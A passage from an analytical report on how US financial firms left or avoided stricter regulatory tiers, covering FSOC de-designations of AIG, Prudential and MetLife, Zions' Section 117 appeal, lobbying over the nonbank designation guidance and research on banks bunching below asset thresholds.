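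These sales did little to reduce the risk from policyholders, which had been one of FSOC's main worries in 2013. Many life insurance policies and annuities (contracts that provide an income, usually in retirement) let customers withdraw their money early. If AIG looked likely to fail, customers might rush to withdraw, and AIG would have to sell bonds in a falling market. In 2013 FSOC thought customers might withdraw even if they had to pay penalties and extra tax. In 2017 it reexamined how policyholders had behaved in the past and concluded that AIG would probably have to sell less than FSOC had feared.

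Three members of the council disagreed, and FSOC published their reasons. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wrote that customers could withdraw as easily as in 2013. He objected that the new analysis relied on failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions. FSOC had reviewed AIG in 2014 and 2015 and kept the designation both times. Richard Cordray, head of the consumer finance agency, wrote that AIG had become smaller "because its business model blew up", whereas GE Capital had deliberately made itself safer.

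Among the members who voted for release, J. Christopher Giancarlo, the derivatives regulator, pointed out that AIG's securities lending, a major source of its losses in 2008, had fallen from $8.2 billion in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2016. Its net derivatives liabilities had halved to $2 billion. J. Mark McWatters, the credit union regulator, argued that FSOC would not designate AIG if it saw the same company under the name "Company X". Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve's chair, also voted for release, although she said in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen* (2017) that regulators had acted "sensibly" when they designated AIG.

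Giancarlo's figures are good evidence that AIG could not collapse again the way it did in 2008, but they don't resolve Gruenberg's objection about policyholders. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right because FSOC blacked out the amounts that customers could withdraw.

AIG's release also depended on how the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) counted votes. The law requires the votes of two-thirds of the members "then serving". FSOC's minutes record six votes for release, three against and one recusal. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, the chair, left out the recused member, so six out of nine was exactly enough. Melvin Watt, the housing finance regulator, who voted against release, counted ten members and said the motion needed seven votes. He also complained that FSOC had considered only what would happen if AIG were in distress, and not whether its activities could threaten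 financial stability even if it weren't.

Prudential had an even weaker claim to have transformed itself. In its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018), FSOC acknowledged that parts of the business had not changed materially. Prudential's market share was stable, and investors and trading partners had about as much at stake in it as before. But its long-term debt had fallen by 31%, its shareholders' equity had risen by 38%, it held more liquid assets, and the largest banks had less exposure to it.

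Much of the case for releasing Prudential again came from a new estimate of how many assets it would have to sell in a crisis. FSOC said it had tested withdrawals that were severe by historical standards and found no significant risk to markets. Gregg Gelzinis of the Center for American Progress objected that Prudential's assets had grown by more than $100 billion and its derivatives exposures by more than 30%. Americans for Financial Reform's *Regulators were wrong to remove Prudential Financial* (2018) also opposed the release, which left no nonbank in the tier.

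The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) recorded a unanimous vote to release Prudential, but Gruenberg and Cordray had left the council by then. In *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Watt (2018) repeated his complaint about the missing second test, but he voted for release because he believed Prudential would pass it.

Both insurers seem to have timed their requests. AIG told FSOC on November 1, 2016 that it was not contesting its designation, then asked for release in July 2017, under a new administration. FSOC released it about ten weeks later. Prudential contested its designation in August 2016. That November it asked FSOC to wait for the appeals court's decision on MetLife, and a year later, when the court had still not ruled, it asked FSOC to resume. FSOC may have overestimated the danger in 2013 and been right to correct itself. Either way, a company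 in a tier that depends on judgment can leave because the regulator has changed its mind, without changing much itself.

### MetLife's retail business

In January 2016, while it was still fighting its designation in court, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its US retail business. It won the case about eleven weeks later. Its chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said that the risk of higher capital requirements had "contributed to our decision", according to Fortune's *Why MetLife Plans to Split Up* (2016). He also expected an independent company to have more focus and flexibility.

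The new company would have about $240 billion in assets, and its businesses had been producing about 20% of MetLife's operating earnings. InvestmentNews' *MetLife weighs spinoff of domestic retail business as CEO seeks less oversight* reported that MetLife's shares rose 6.6% on the news.

Much of the business that left MetLife was risky. A variable annuity is a retirement product whose value rises and falls with its investments. Some guarantee the customer a minimum income or withdrawal even if markets fall, in which case the insurer bears the loss. The companies that MetLife planned to separate held about 60% of its US variable annuities by value, and 75% of those with such guarantees, according to Retirement Income Journal's *MetLife to Let VA Liabilities Go*. MetLife kept a block of older retail policies that it no longer sold.

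The guarantees remained after MetLife separated the business. Two smaller insurers may still be safer than one large one, because the failure of either would do less damage. But a market crash would hurt every company that had sold these guarantees, so several might get into trouble together. The new company was also less diversified than MetLife.

MetLife went ahead with the split after winning in court. In MetLife's *New Name Embodies Promise to Consumers* (July 2016), Kandarian again talked about focus and flexibility. This suggests that designation was not the only reason for the split. But the government was still appealing, so MetLife also had reason to prepare for losing the appeal.

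### Zions and the "Hotel California" provision

Zions, a Utah bank with about $66 billion in assets, changed only its legal form. Like most large US banks, it had a parent holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervised. In 2018 Zions merged the holding company into the bank, leaving no bank holding company.

During the 2008 crisis, some investment banks became bank holding companies, which gave them better access to government support. Legislators worried that these firms would drop the status once stricter rules arrived. Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010 and took part in the government's main program for putting capital into banks. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Federal Reserve supervises it and any successor as if FSOC had designated them. Lawyers named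 this the "Hotel California" provision, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave.

The fixed date makes the provision hard to avoid, because shrinking later does not change a company's size on that date. Zions had about $51 billion in assets that day, just over the threshold. It had received $1.4 billion from the program, and repaying it all in 2012 did not exempt it from the provision.

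A company's only way out is to appeal to FSOC, which applies the same test and needs the same two-thirds majority as when it designates a nonbank. Zions appealed in April 2018, before the merger, and FSOC decided that it could rule in advance, so Zions did not have to merge first and risk losing the appeal afterward.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) granted the appeal in September. It found that other financial firms had little exposure to Zions, that deposit insurance protected many of its customers and that a forced sale of its assets would probably have little effect on markets. Zions had a large share of deposits in some states but a small share nationally. It would also remain under close supervision as a national bank, and if it failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could wind it up under the ordinary rules for banks.

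The merger removed almost no risk. The bank already held 99.7% of the group's assets, and the holding company's shareholders received the same proportions of the bank. By the time FSOC ruled, Congress had raised the threshold for banks well above Zions' size, so Zions no longer needed the merger to escape the enhanced standards and mainly gained from having one fewer supervisor. Section 117 still used the old $50 billion threshold, so if Zions had merged without winning its appeal, it would have become subject to rules it could have avoided by not merging.

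### Barclays and Deutsche Bank

Two foreign banks used a similar method with much more at stake. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve exempted the US holding company of a well-capitalized foreign bank from American capital requirements. The Act ended this exemption for bank holding companies, with a transition period until July 2015.

Barclays in 2010 and Deutsche Bank in 2012 reorganized their American subsidiaries so that the company holding each bank's large securities business no longer counted as a bank holding company. The requirement no longer applied to that company, even though the securities business carried on as before.

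The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 with a rule requiring any foreign bank with at least $50 billion in US assets outside its branches to put nearly all its American subsidiaries under one holding company. That company had to meet US capital requirements whether or not it owned a bank. The rule took effect in July 2016, so the reorganizations probably gained the two banks little more than a year.

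### From risk reduction to relabelling

The table ranks the cases by how much of the underlying risk the firm removed.

| Rank | Case | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GE Capital | It could cover its short-term funding several times over, and no longer relied on money market funds |
| 2 | AIG | It cut derivatives and securities lending, but customers could still withdraw their savings |
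| 3–4 | Prudential | It had less debt and more equity, but was larger |
| 3–4 | MetLife | It became smaller, but the guarantees moved to a new company |
| 5 | Zions | The same bank held almost all the assets before and after |
| 6 | Barclays and Deutsche Bank | Large securities businesses continued in companies with a different legal status |

It is hard to say whether Prudential or MetLife did more to reduce the risk it posed. Prudential's extra equity made it less likely to fail, while MetLife's split reduced the damage its failure could do. FSOC's test is mainly about damage, which favors MetLife, but only if the company it split off would not fail in the same crisis.

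Zions removed no more risk than Barclays and Deutsche Bank did, but it ranks above them because FSOC examined it and found little risk to remove. Its change of legal form therefore did not leave a dangerous firm outside the stricter tier. Section 117 required that examination before Zions could benefit from its merger. The two foreign banks faced no equivalent test, and the Federal Reserve had to write a new rule after they had reorganized.

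## Lobbying to change the designation rule

A lawsuit or restructuring gets one company out of a stricter tier, but lobbying to change the rule can keep a whole industry out. Such lobbying is legitimate, and regulators need to hear from the firms they might designate. It should be judged by whether the firms' arguments were good and whether the new rules still caught dangerous firms.

FSOC's guidance on designating nonbanks has changed direction with each recent change of president, and in 2018 Congress raised the size threshold for banks. The guidance is not binding, but it matters to companies because they can sue if FSOC breaks any commitment in it. MetLife won its case largely because FSOC had departed from its guidance. In its latest proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), FSOC acknowledges that it would have to admit and explain any departure.

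### The 2012 guidance and the asset managers

Under its 2012 guidance, FSOC first used a numerical screen to pick companies to examine more closely. These had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. FSOC could still choose a company below these thresholds.

Insurance Journal reported in 2013 that business groups had warned of lawsuits if FSOC designated any companies before regulators finished a rule on which companies counted as mainly financial. FSOC said it did not have to wait, but the Federal Reserve adopted the rule that spring, before the first designations.

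Asset managers, which invest other people's money, had more success. In September 2013 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research published a study for FSOC of how asset managers might threaten financial stability. Journalists soon reported that BlackRock, which managed more than $4 trillion, and Fidelity were under review. The industry attacked the study's data and its premise. It argued that clients own the investments and bear the losses, that managers borrow little, and that clients of a failed manager can move their money to a competitor. Bank-style capital requirements, it said, would therefore guard against losses that managers would never bear.

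The study put more emphasis on the risk that investors would leave a fund all at once and cause a fire sale. Money market funds had suffered a run like this in 2008, after one of them lost money on Lehman's debt. Extra capital at BlackRock would do little to stop such a run, but rules on how all similar funds handle withdrawals might do more. This is a strong argument for an activities-based approach, in which regulators address a risky practice across all firms before, or instead of, designating individual firms.

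In July 2014 FSOC told its staff to concentrate on products and activities across the industry, and it never designated an asset manager. The industry still got some new regulation in 2016, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required mutual funds to manage the risk that they could not meet withdrawals. It is hard to say how much FSOC changed course because of lobbying and how much because the argument was right. FSOC still accepts part of that argument, and its 2026 proposal distinguishes between assets a company owns and assets it manages for others.

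### The 2019 and 2023 versions

In December 2019 FSOC voted unanimously to extend the activities-based approach to all nonbanks, according to regreport.info's *Guidance 'transforms' non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). The council would ask existing regulators to deal with risky activities and consider designating a company only in rare instances. It also promised to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation and to assess how likely the company was to get into distress, two things it had failed to do for MetLife.

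FSOC dropped all three commitments in November 2023, under President Biden, so that it could respond to threats from any source. The March 2026 proposal would restore them.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities before companies | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress | Promised, but not assessed for MetLife | Yes | No | Yes |
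| What counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | "Severe damage" |
| Companies designated | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last row is awkward for both sides, because FSOC designated no firms under the looser 2023 rules either. The agencies on the council told CIGFO's auditors that the 2023 process let FSOC do its job. The auditors did not say whether they considered the guidance adequate, because FSOC was about to change it.

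### How designation would work under the 2026 proposal

FSOC would take these steps in order:

1. It monitors markets for risky products and practices. When it finds one, it asks what could trigger a crisis, how the damage would spread and how bad it would be.
2. It asks existing regulators to act. It can request a written reply by a set date or publish a formal recommendation, but it cannot force an agency to follow one.
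3. If the risk remains, it can start a preliminary review of a company, using mainly public information and what other regulators know. The company gets at least 60 days' notice before FSOC votes on going further.
4. It identifies what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and generally expects them to do it within 180 days.
5. If that fails, it can vote for an in-depth review, followed by a proposed designation, a hearing and a final vote.

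CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation*, a summary from a commercial real estate finance group, describes an "off-ramp" that would let a company remove a threat before being designated. Companies could already make changes during FSOC's review, but under the proposal FSOC would also tell them which changes might help. GE Capital needed almost three years as a designated company to shrink enough to shed the designation, and an off-ramp might achieve the same reduction in risk sooner and more cheaply.

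A company that takes the off-ramp never comes under Federal Reserve supervision, so there may be nobody to stop it from slowly rebuilding the same risk afterward. FSOC could open a new review, but only if it noticed the risk returning. The 180 days are also an expectation rather than a deadline, and FSOC concedes that costs could rise if a company does not carry out all the steps.

Under the cost-benefit test, FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. It would quantify both where it could, and explain why when it could not. The costs include compliance, extra capital and any reduction in credit to the wider economy. The main benefit is making a financial crisis less likely or less severe.

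FSOC would still have to estimate the cost of standards that do not exist yet. For a company that does mainly bank-like business, FSOC may use the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a proxy. It has no similar proxy for insurers or asset managers.

The benefits are even harder to estimate. Suppose that designation would cost $500 million a year and that the company's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion. Designation would be worthwhile if it reduced the annual probability of failure by at least 0.05 percentage points:

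$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005

Nobody can tell whether new rules have cut a company's chance of failing from 0.30% to 0.25% a year. The result would depend heavily on assumptions, and officials who dislike designation could easily choose ones that rule it out. FSOC does keep some discretion, because it would assess the likelihood of distress assuming a weak economy and an already stressed financial system, and it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely.

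**Economic growth.** FSOC would for the first time treat impediments to growth as a possible risk to financial stability, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) points out. Burdensome regulation could count as such an impediment. In its cost-benefit test, FSOC would also consider how designating a company might slow the economy. Growth is a poor guide to whether a lender is safe. It helps borrowers repay their debts, but a credit boom can raise growth for years before ending in a crisis.

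FSOC has not finalized the proposal, as far as the public record shows. Staff presented the public comments at the July 15 meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the September 29 meeting, does not list the guidance among the topics. The 2023 guidance therefore appears still in force.

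### Who asked for what

On July 14, 2025, 19 trade associations representing insurers, fund managers, mortgage lenders, crypto companies and others wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Investment Adviser Association [IAA], 2025). They asked him to restore the 2019 guidance, under which FSOC would address risky activities before considering individual companies for designation. Before designating a company, FSOC would also have to analyze the costs and benefits and assess how likely the company was to fail. The associations also wanted FSOC to look for ways to limit how far a future administration could change the guidance again, perhaps through Congress.

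The 2026 proposal gave the associations almost everything on the first list, but the letter probably did not cause it. Bessent had told a House committee two months earlier that FSOC was already reassessing the 2023 guidance, and the House Financial Services Committee (2025) had criticized that guidance in March. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC and sits on FSOC, went further than the associations, calling nonbank designation "misguided from the start" in remarks published as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025).

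In SIFMA's *FSOC Improvement Act 2025 (Joint Trades)* (2025), the associations also backed a bipartisan bill that would require FSOC to consider alternatives before designating a company. A later council could not drop that requirement just by rewriting its guidance.

When FSOC asked for comments on the proposal, 20 associations sent a letter of support. In the letter, also posted by IAA (2026), they argued that the MetLife ruling had affirmed both the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likely distress. They were right about the cost-benefit analysis, but Collyer's ruling had not affirmed the assessment of likely distress.

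Three campaign groups, Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, asked FSOC to keep the 2023 guidance and use it. Their *Comment to FSOC* (Public Citizen, 2026) suggests evaluating large property insurers and nonbank mortgage lenders for designation, partly because climate disasters are increasing insurers' losses. It also calls a mandatory cost-benefit analysis "contrary to statute", which is hard to reconcile with Collyer's ruling that FSOC had to consider costs.

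### Would designation still be usable?

Supporters of the activities-based approach say it treats similar risks alike. If FSOC designated only one of two similar mortgage lenders, borrowers might move to the other and take the risk with them. The designated lender would lose business for reasons unrelated to how well it was run. Bessent made a version of this argument when the U.S. Treasury announced the proposal, saying that FSOC should look first at risky practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms".

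The campaign groups answer that FSOC cannot regulate activities itself. It can only make recommendations, which other regulators may ignore, and some nonbanks have no federal regulator to receive them. They also doubt that FSOC could spot a company in trouble early enough, since Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank both looked healthy shortly before they failed.

Delay is the more serious problem. A 180-day off-ramp would have stretched the 17 months FSOC spent on MetLife to almost two years, not counting time spent waiting for other regulators to act. FSOC names delay as the proposal's main economic cost. It could still legally act faster in an emergency, but designation is meant to make a company safer before one occurs.

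The law firm Debevoise, whose clients include financial companies, expects the proposal to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026). It is not yet clear whether that would make designation unusable. No company was designated under the easier 2023 rules, so the council members' willingness to designate may matter more than the number of steps.

An activities-based approach suits mutual funds, where many firms share the same weakness. It would have suited AIG less well, because the danger came from how much risk a single company had taken on. FSOC could decide case by case whether to use this approach or designate individual firms. The proposal's weak point is that FSOC would normally have to try the activities-based approach first.

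### The 2018 threshold for banks

Regional banks lobbied against the $50 billion asset threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act, arguing that it put ordinary lenders in the same tier as the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold. SVB had about $40 billion in assets and was growing. Becker said that the bank posed no systemic risk and that complying with the rules above the threshold would divert money from lending to young companies.

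Many people outside the banking industry agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018, which passed the Senate 67–31 with bipartisan support. Most banks with $50–100 billion in assets left the tier. For those with $100–250 billion, the Federal Reserve could decide which standards to keep, and in 2019 it applied much lighter standards to most of them.

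SVB then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to pull their money out quickly. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

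Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that partly blamed the looser rules. It estimated that under the earlier requirements SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, and 17% short in February 2023. SVB's first Federal Reserve stress test was also not due until 2024. Barr concluded that the changes, along with pressure to supervise banks less assertively, had made it harder to deal with SVB's problems in time.

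Defenders of the 2018 law reply that SVB's managers had failed at one of the most basic tasks in banking, protecting the bank against rising interest rates. Barr's review found the same failure, and also that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses and acted too slowly. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, so SVB might well have passed it. Congress had also left the Federal Reserve free to keep stricter rules for a bank of SVB's size, but regulators relaxed the liquidity requirement.

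The liquidity shortfall is the best evidence against the looser rules, because having to close a 9% gap in December would have forced SVB to confront its problems three months before the run. But closing that gap would not have been enough for SVB to survive the run, because it lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day and its unrealized bond losses were almost as large as its equity. The looser rules probably gave SVB more time to get into trouble without being the main reason it failed.

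SVB's failure did more damage to the idea behind the new threshold, that a bank well below $250 billion could usually fail without endangering the system. Two days after closing SVB, the government invoked a systemic risk exception to protect all of the bank's depositors, including the uninsured. It did the same for Signature Bank, which had only about $110 billion in assets.

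## Keeping assets just below a fixed threshold

Raising a threshold does not help a bank about to reach the new one. Its cheapest way to stay out of the stricter tier may be to stop growing. Banks rarely announce this, so researchers look for bunching, an unusually large number of banks just below the threshold.

Most of the evidence comes from two asset thresholds, $10 billion and $250 million, that have little to do with systemic importance. The results are much clearer at these lower thresholds because the United States has many small banks and only a handful near the thresholds for the largest banks.

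### How researchers measure bunching

To measure avoidance, researchers estimate how many banks would be just below a threshold without the rule and subtract that from the number they observe. A count alone would not show avoidance, because small banks always outnumber large ones.

Suppose a rule applies to banks once their assets reach $10 billion. The hypothetical figures in this table count bank-years, so a bank that stays in the same size range for three years counts three times.

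| Assets | Expected without the rule | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| $9–9.5 billion | 13 | 16 | +3 |
| $9.5–10 billion | 12 | 22 | +10 |
| $10–10.5 billion | 11 | 4 | −7 |
| $10.5–11 billion | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| $11–12 billion | 18 | 16 | −2 |

There are about 50% more bank-years than expected between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, an excess of 13. The same number are missing above the $10 billion threshold, few of them beyond $11 billion. This suggests that most banks would not give up more than about $1 billion of growth to avoid the rule.

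The "expected" column is hard to estimate. In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) estimated it in two ways for a $250 million threshold that regulators introduced in 1995. First, they took the distribution of bank sizes from before the rule and scaled it so that the totals matched for banks too small to be affected. This assumes that nothing else changed the distribution near the threshold. Second, they fitted a smooth curve to data from after the rule, leaving out sizes around the threshold, and extended the curve across the gap. This needs no earlier data, but the result depends on the shape of the curve.

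The first method gave an excess of 598 bank-years between 1996 and 2004, and the second gave 410. Both show that banks avoided the threshold, but the second estimate is almost a third lower. The number of separate banks could be fairly small, since 598 bank-years would be about 66 banks if every avoider had stayed below the threshold for all nine years.

Banks might also bunch below a threshold because they prefer round numbers, so researchers repeat the calculation at round numbers where no rule applies. Cespedes and colleagues found no bunching at $250 million before the reform, and none at $150 million or $350 million after it.

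### The $10 billion threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act made it expensive for a bank to grow past $10 billion in assets. Above that size, a consumer regulator created by the act examines the bank, and a cap cuts its debit card fees roughly in half. Originally, the bank also had to run annual stress tests.

*Fear of $10 Billion*, a 2016 Liberty Street Economics post by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed, examined banks with $9–11 billion in assets. In the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act, 48% of the quarterly observations of these banks were below $10 billion, compared with 77% afterward. Morgan and Yang found no such shift among banks with $7–9 billion or $11–13 billion.

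The study also tracked banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets. Before the Act, 25 of 167 observations (15%) were followed by four straight quarters above $10 billion. Afterward, only 16 of 217 (7%) were.

Near the start of the post, Morgan and Yang wrote that they had seen "no systematic evidence" of avoidance, but they were referring to the time before their own analysis. The first version also had two column headings swapped in the table of crossings, which made banks look more likely to cross after the Act. Morgan and Yang corrected the error the same day.

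*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) uses a simpler measure, the number of banks up to 20% below a threshold divided by the number up to 20% above it.

| Threshold | Ratio, 2003–2006 | Ratio, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion (no rule) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The result at $10 billion is solid, with an average of about 23 banks just below the threshold and 8 just above it in the later period. At $50 billion the averages were only 3.4 and 1.8, so if a single bank had moved up across the threshold, there would have been more banks above than below.

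In *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, Dhasmana (2026) also found bunching at $10 billion. She tested for a sudden drop in the number of banks at the threshold and found none in 2006–2009 (p = 0.7) but a clear one in 2012–2019 (p = 0.0002).

Hou and Warusawitharana cite a contrary finding by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who studied the debit card cap and concluded that banks had raised fees on deposit accounts rather than strategically avoiding the threshold. But the cap is only one of the rules that start at $10 billion, and a bank willing to accept the cap might still want to avoid the rules as a whole.

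### What banks give up to stay small

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged more for commercial loans. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found slower growth. Banks near $10 billion took in fewer new deposits and bought fewer securities, but their small-business lending and loan rates did not change. Ballew and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured new lending with syndicated loans, which groups of banks make together and which come mostly from the largest banks.

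This dispute matters because shareholders lose some profit if banks avoid the threshold by buying fewer securities, but borrowers lose too if banks do it by lending less. Borrowers may also be worse off when a bank crosses the threshold. Dhasmana found that after the Act, banks above $10 billion charged more for government-backed small-business loans and made them smaller, with shorter terms.

Bunching can also show how costly a rule is. A bank that holds itself at $10 billion when it would rather have $11 billion must think that the rule costs more than the growth is worth. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this reasoning to estimate what the Dodd-Frank rules cost banks. They looked for the marginal bank, the one that would be equally well off staying below the threshold or growing past it and paying. In their model the cost depends only on *r*,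 the size that bank would choose without the rule, divided by the threshold:

cost as a share of profits = 1 − (1 + ln *r*) ÷ *r*

They estimated that the marginal bank at the $10 billion threshold would have had about $11 billion in assets. That makes *r* about 1.1 and the cost about 0.4% of annual profits. Their exact estimate was 0.41%, and the rules that started at $50 billion added another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs totaled $4.16 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

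Banks reported much higher costs in the two surveys that Alvero and colleagues compare with their estimates, which put the cost at 1.8% and 9.9% of profits. The researchers suspect that banks exaggerate in surveys to get the rules relaxed. The researchers' method gave sensible results in several checks. It found no cost before the Dodd-Frank Act or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no rules started. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion, although the researchers had only a year of data.

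But the low estimate depends heavily on what the last billion dollars of assets earns. In the model, a growing bank has to offer depositors higher rates, so giving up its last billion barely reduces profit. If that billion instead earned 1.6%, the average in the data, staying at $10 billion rather than $11 billion would cost the bank $16 million a year. That is about 10% of its profits, almost exactly the higher survey figure.

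That is an extreme case, because a bank whose last billion was as profitable as its first would want to keep growing. The true cost is probably somewhere in between. Banks have a reason to exaggerate it, but we can't tell from bunching alone by how much.

### Jumping past the threshold

In 2013 Old National, an Indiana bank with $9.65 billion in assets, sold a leasing portfolio, some mortgages and other low-yielding assets to avoid ending up slightly over $10 billion. Banking Exchange's *Banks' $10 billion question* reported that Old National's chief executive called that position "half-pregnant". He expected the bank to cross $10 billion in the first half of 2014, possibly by buying another bank, and to reach $12 billion by the end of that year.

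Regulators check a bank's size at the end of the year and apply the cap on debit card fees the following July. A bank that crossed the threshold in January therefore had about 18 months before its fees fell.

Many banks seem to have followed the same plan. Ballew and colleagues found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion in assets, then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by making acquisitions. Nicoletti explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that much of the cost of the new rules is fixed, so a bank that has to pay it wants to spread it over more assets, and that buying another bank is the quickest way to get them.

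*Bright Lines* (2018), a policy brief from the Wharton business school, compares banks near the threshold with similar banks before the Act. After the Act, banks near the threshold were more likely to make an acquisition, paid more for it and chose larger targets. Ballew and colleagues also found that the targets were riskier. A rule meant to supervise larger banks more closely therefore encouraged some banks to grow and take on more risk, although they came under that supervision once they crossed the threshold.

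Most banks that kept their assets just below $10 billion did so only temporarily. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Hou and Warusawitharana counted far more than three banks just below the threshold in 2015–2017, so if the two counts are comparable, most of those banks had reached that size recently.

In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, Marsh and Jacobs (2026) followed surviving banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010. By the end of 2024, 61 of them had crossed that threshold.

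| Banks below $10 billion in 2010 | Median growth per year | Without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Reached $10–50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Passed $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | about 7% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks would have grown only slightly faster than the ones that stayed small. This fits the idea that banks use acquisitions to jump past the threshold, but it is weak evidence that the threshold caused the mergers. Banks that buy other banks grow faster wherever the threshold is, and grouping banks by their final size necessarily puts the fast growers in the higher groups.

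Inflation also pushes banks toward a fixed threshold. Prices rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2024, so a bank with $10 billion in assets in 2010 would have needed about $14 billion in 2024 to stay the same size in real terms. In October 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested linking the thresholds to inflation, while Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, preferred linking them to growth (S&P Global, 2025). Either change would stop inflation alone from pushing banks over the threshold, but a bank just below it would still have a reason to stay there.

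### The effects on borrowers at $250 million

The best evidence on who gets hurt comes from much smaller banks. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend where they operate, including in poorer neighborhoods. From 1995, regulators applied a tougher version to banks with at least $250 million in assets. These banks faced two extra tests, had to publish data on their small-business loans, and were examined every two years instead of every five. A bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million at the end of either of the previous two years.

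Cespedes and colleagues compared banks that had $200–250 million in assets in 1994 with other banks below $350 million. After the reform, the banks near the threshold grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. That was a lot of growth to give up, since the average bank in the data grew by about 6% a year after inflation.

Their loan growth also fell by 5.2 percentage points relative to other banks. They became 1.3–2.2 points less likely, compared with their other mortgages, to approve mortgages for the lower-income borrowers and neighborhoods the Act was meant to help. Other banks did not make up the difference.

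In counties that depended more on these banks, the share of small businesses also fell slightly faster, and there were about 4% fewer patents from individuals and small or new firms. I would put less weight on these results than on the mortgage ones, because they depend on a longer chain of causes and the patent estimate is only just statistically significant.

Staying small did not clearly make the banks safer or more dangerous. Their cash growth slowed more than their loan growth, which left them with less to cover sudden withdrawals. But they funded themselves with more equity, and slightly fewer of their loans went bad. The banks really were smaller than they would otherwise have been, but their size was a poor guide to their risk.

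In 2005 regulators created a middle category for banks with $250 million to $1 billion in assets and relaxed the tests for them. Banks stopped bunching just below $250 million and did not start bunching just below $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already paid for the staff and systems that the full tests required, so they had little to gain from staying in the middle category. If so, firms are less likely to bunch below a threshold when they have already met the stricter rules that apply above it.

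### A test of graduated tiers

After Congress raised the main threshold for large banks in 2018, regulators replaced the single tier above $50 billion with four tiers, under "tailoring" rules that took effect at the end of 2019. The rules sort banks mainly by total assets, but also by four other risk indicators (OCC, 2019), including short-term wholesale funding and cross-border activity. A bank can therefore stay below an asset threshold and still be placed in a higher category.

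| Category | Total assets | Main changes from the category below |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100–250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years; liquidity rules |
| III | $250–700 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every year; tighter liquidity rules; an extra leverage requirement |
| II | $700 billion or more | Must count unrealized gains and losses on some securities in its capital |
| I | Global systemically important banks | Capital surcharge and other loss-absorbing requirements |

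The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) uses data from 2016 to 2023 to compare bank sizes before and after regulators removed the $50 billion threshold. Before the removal, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below the threshold. Afterward, banks bunched less just below $50 billion and grew past it about twice as often.

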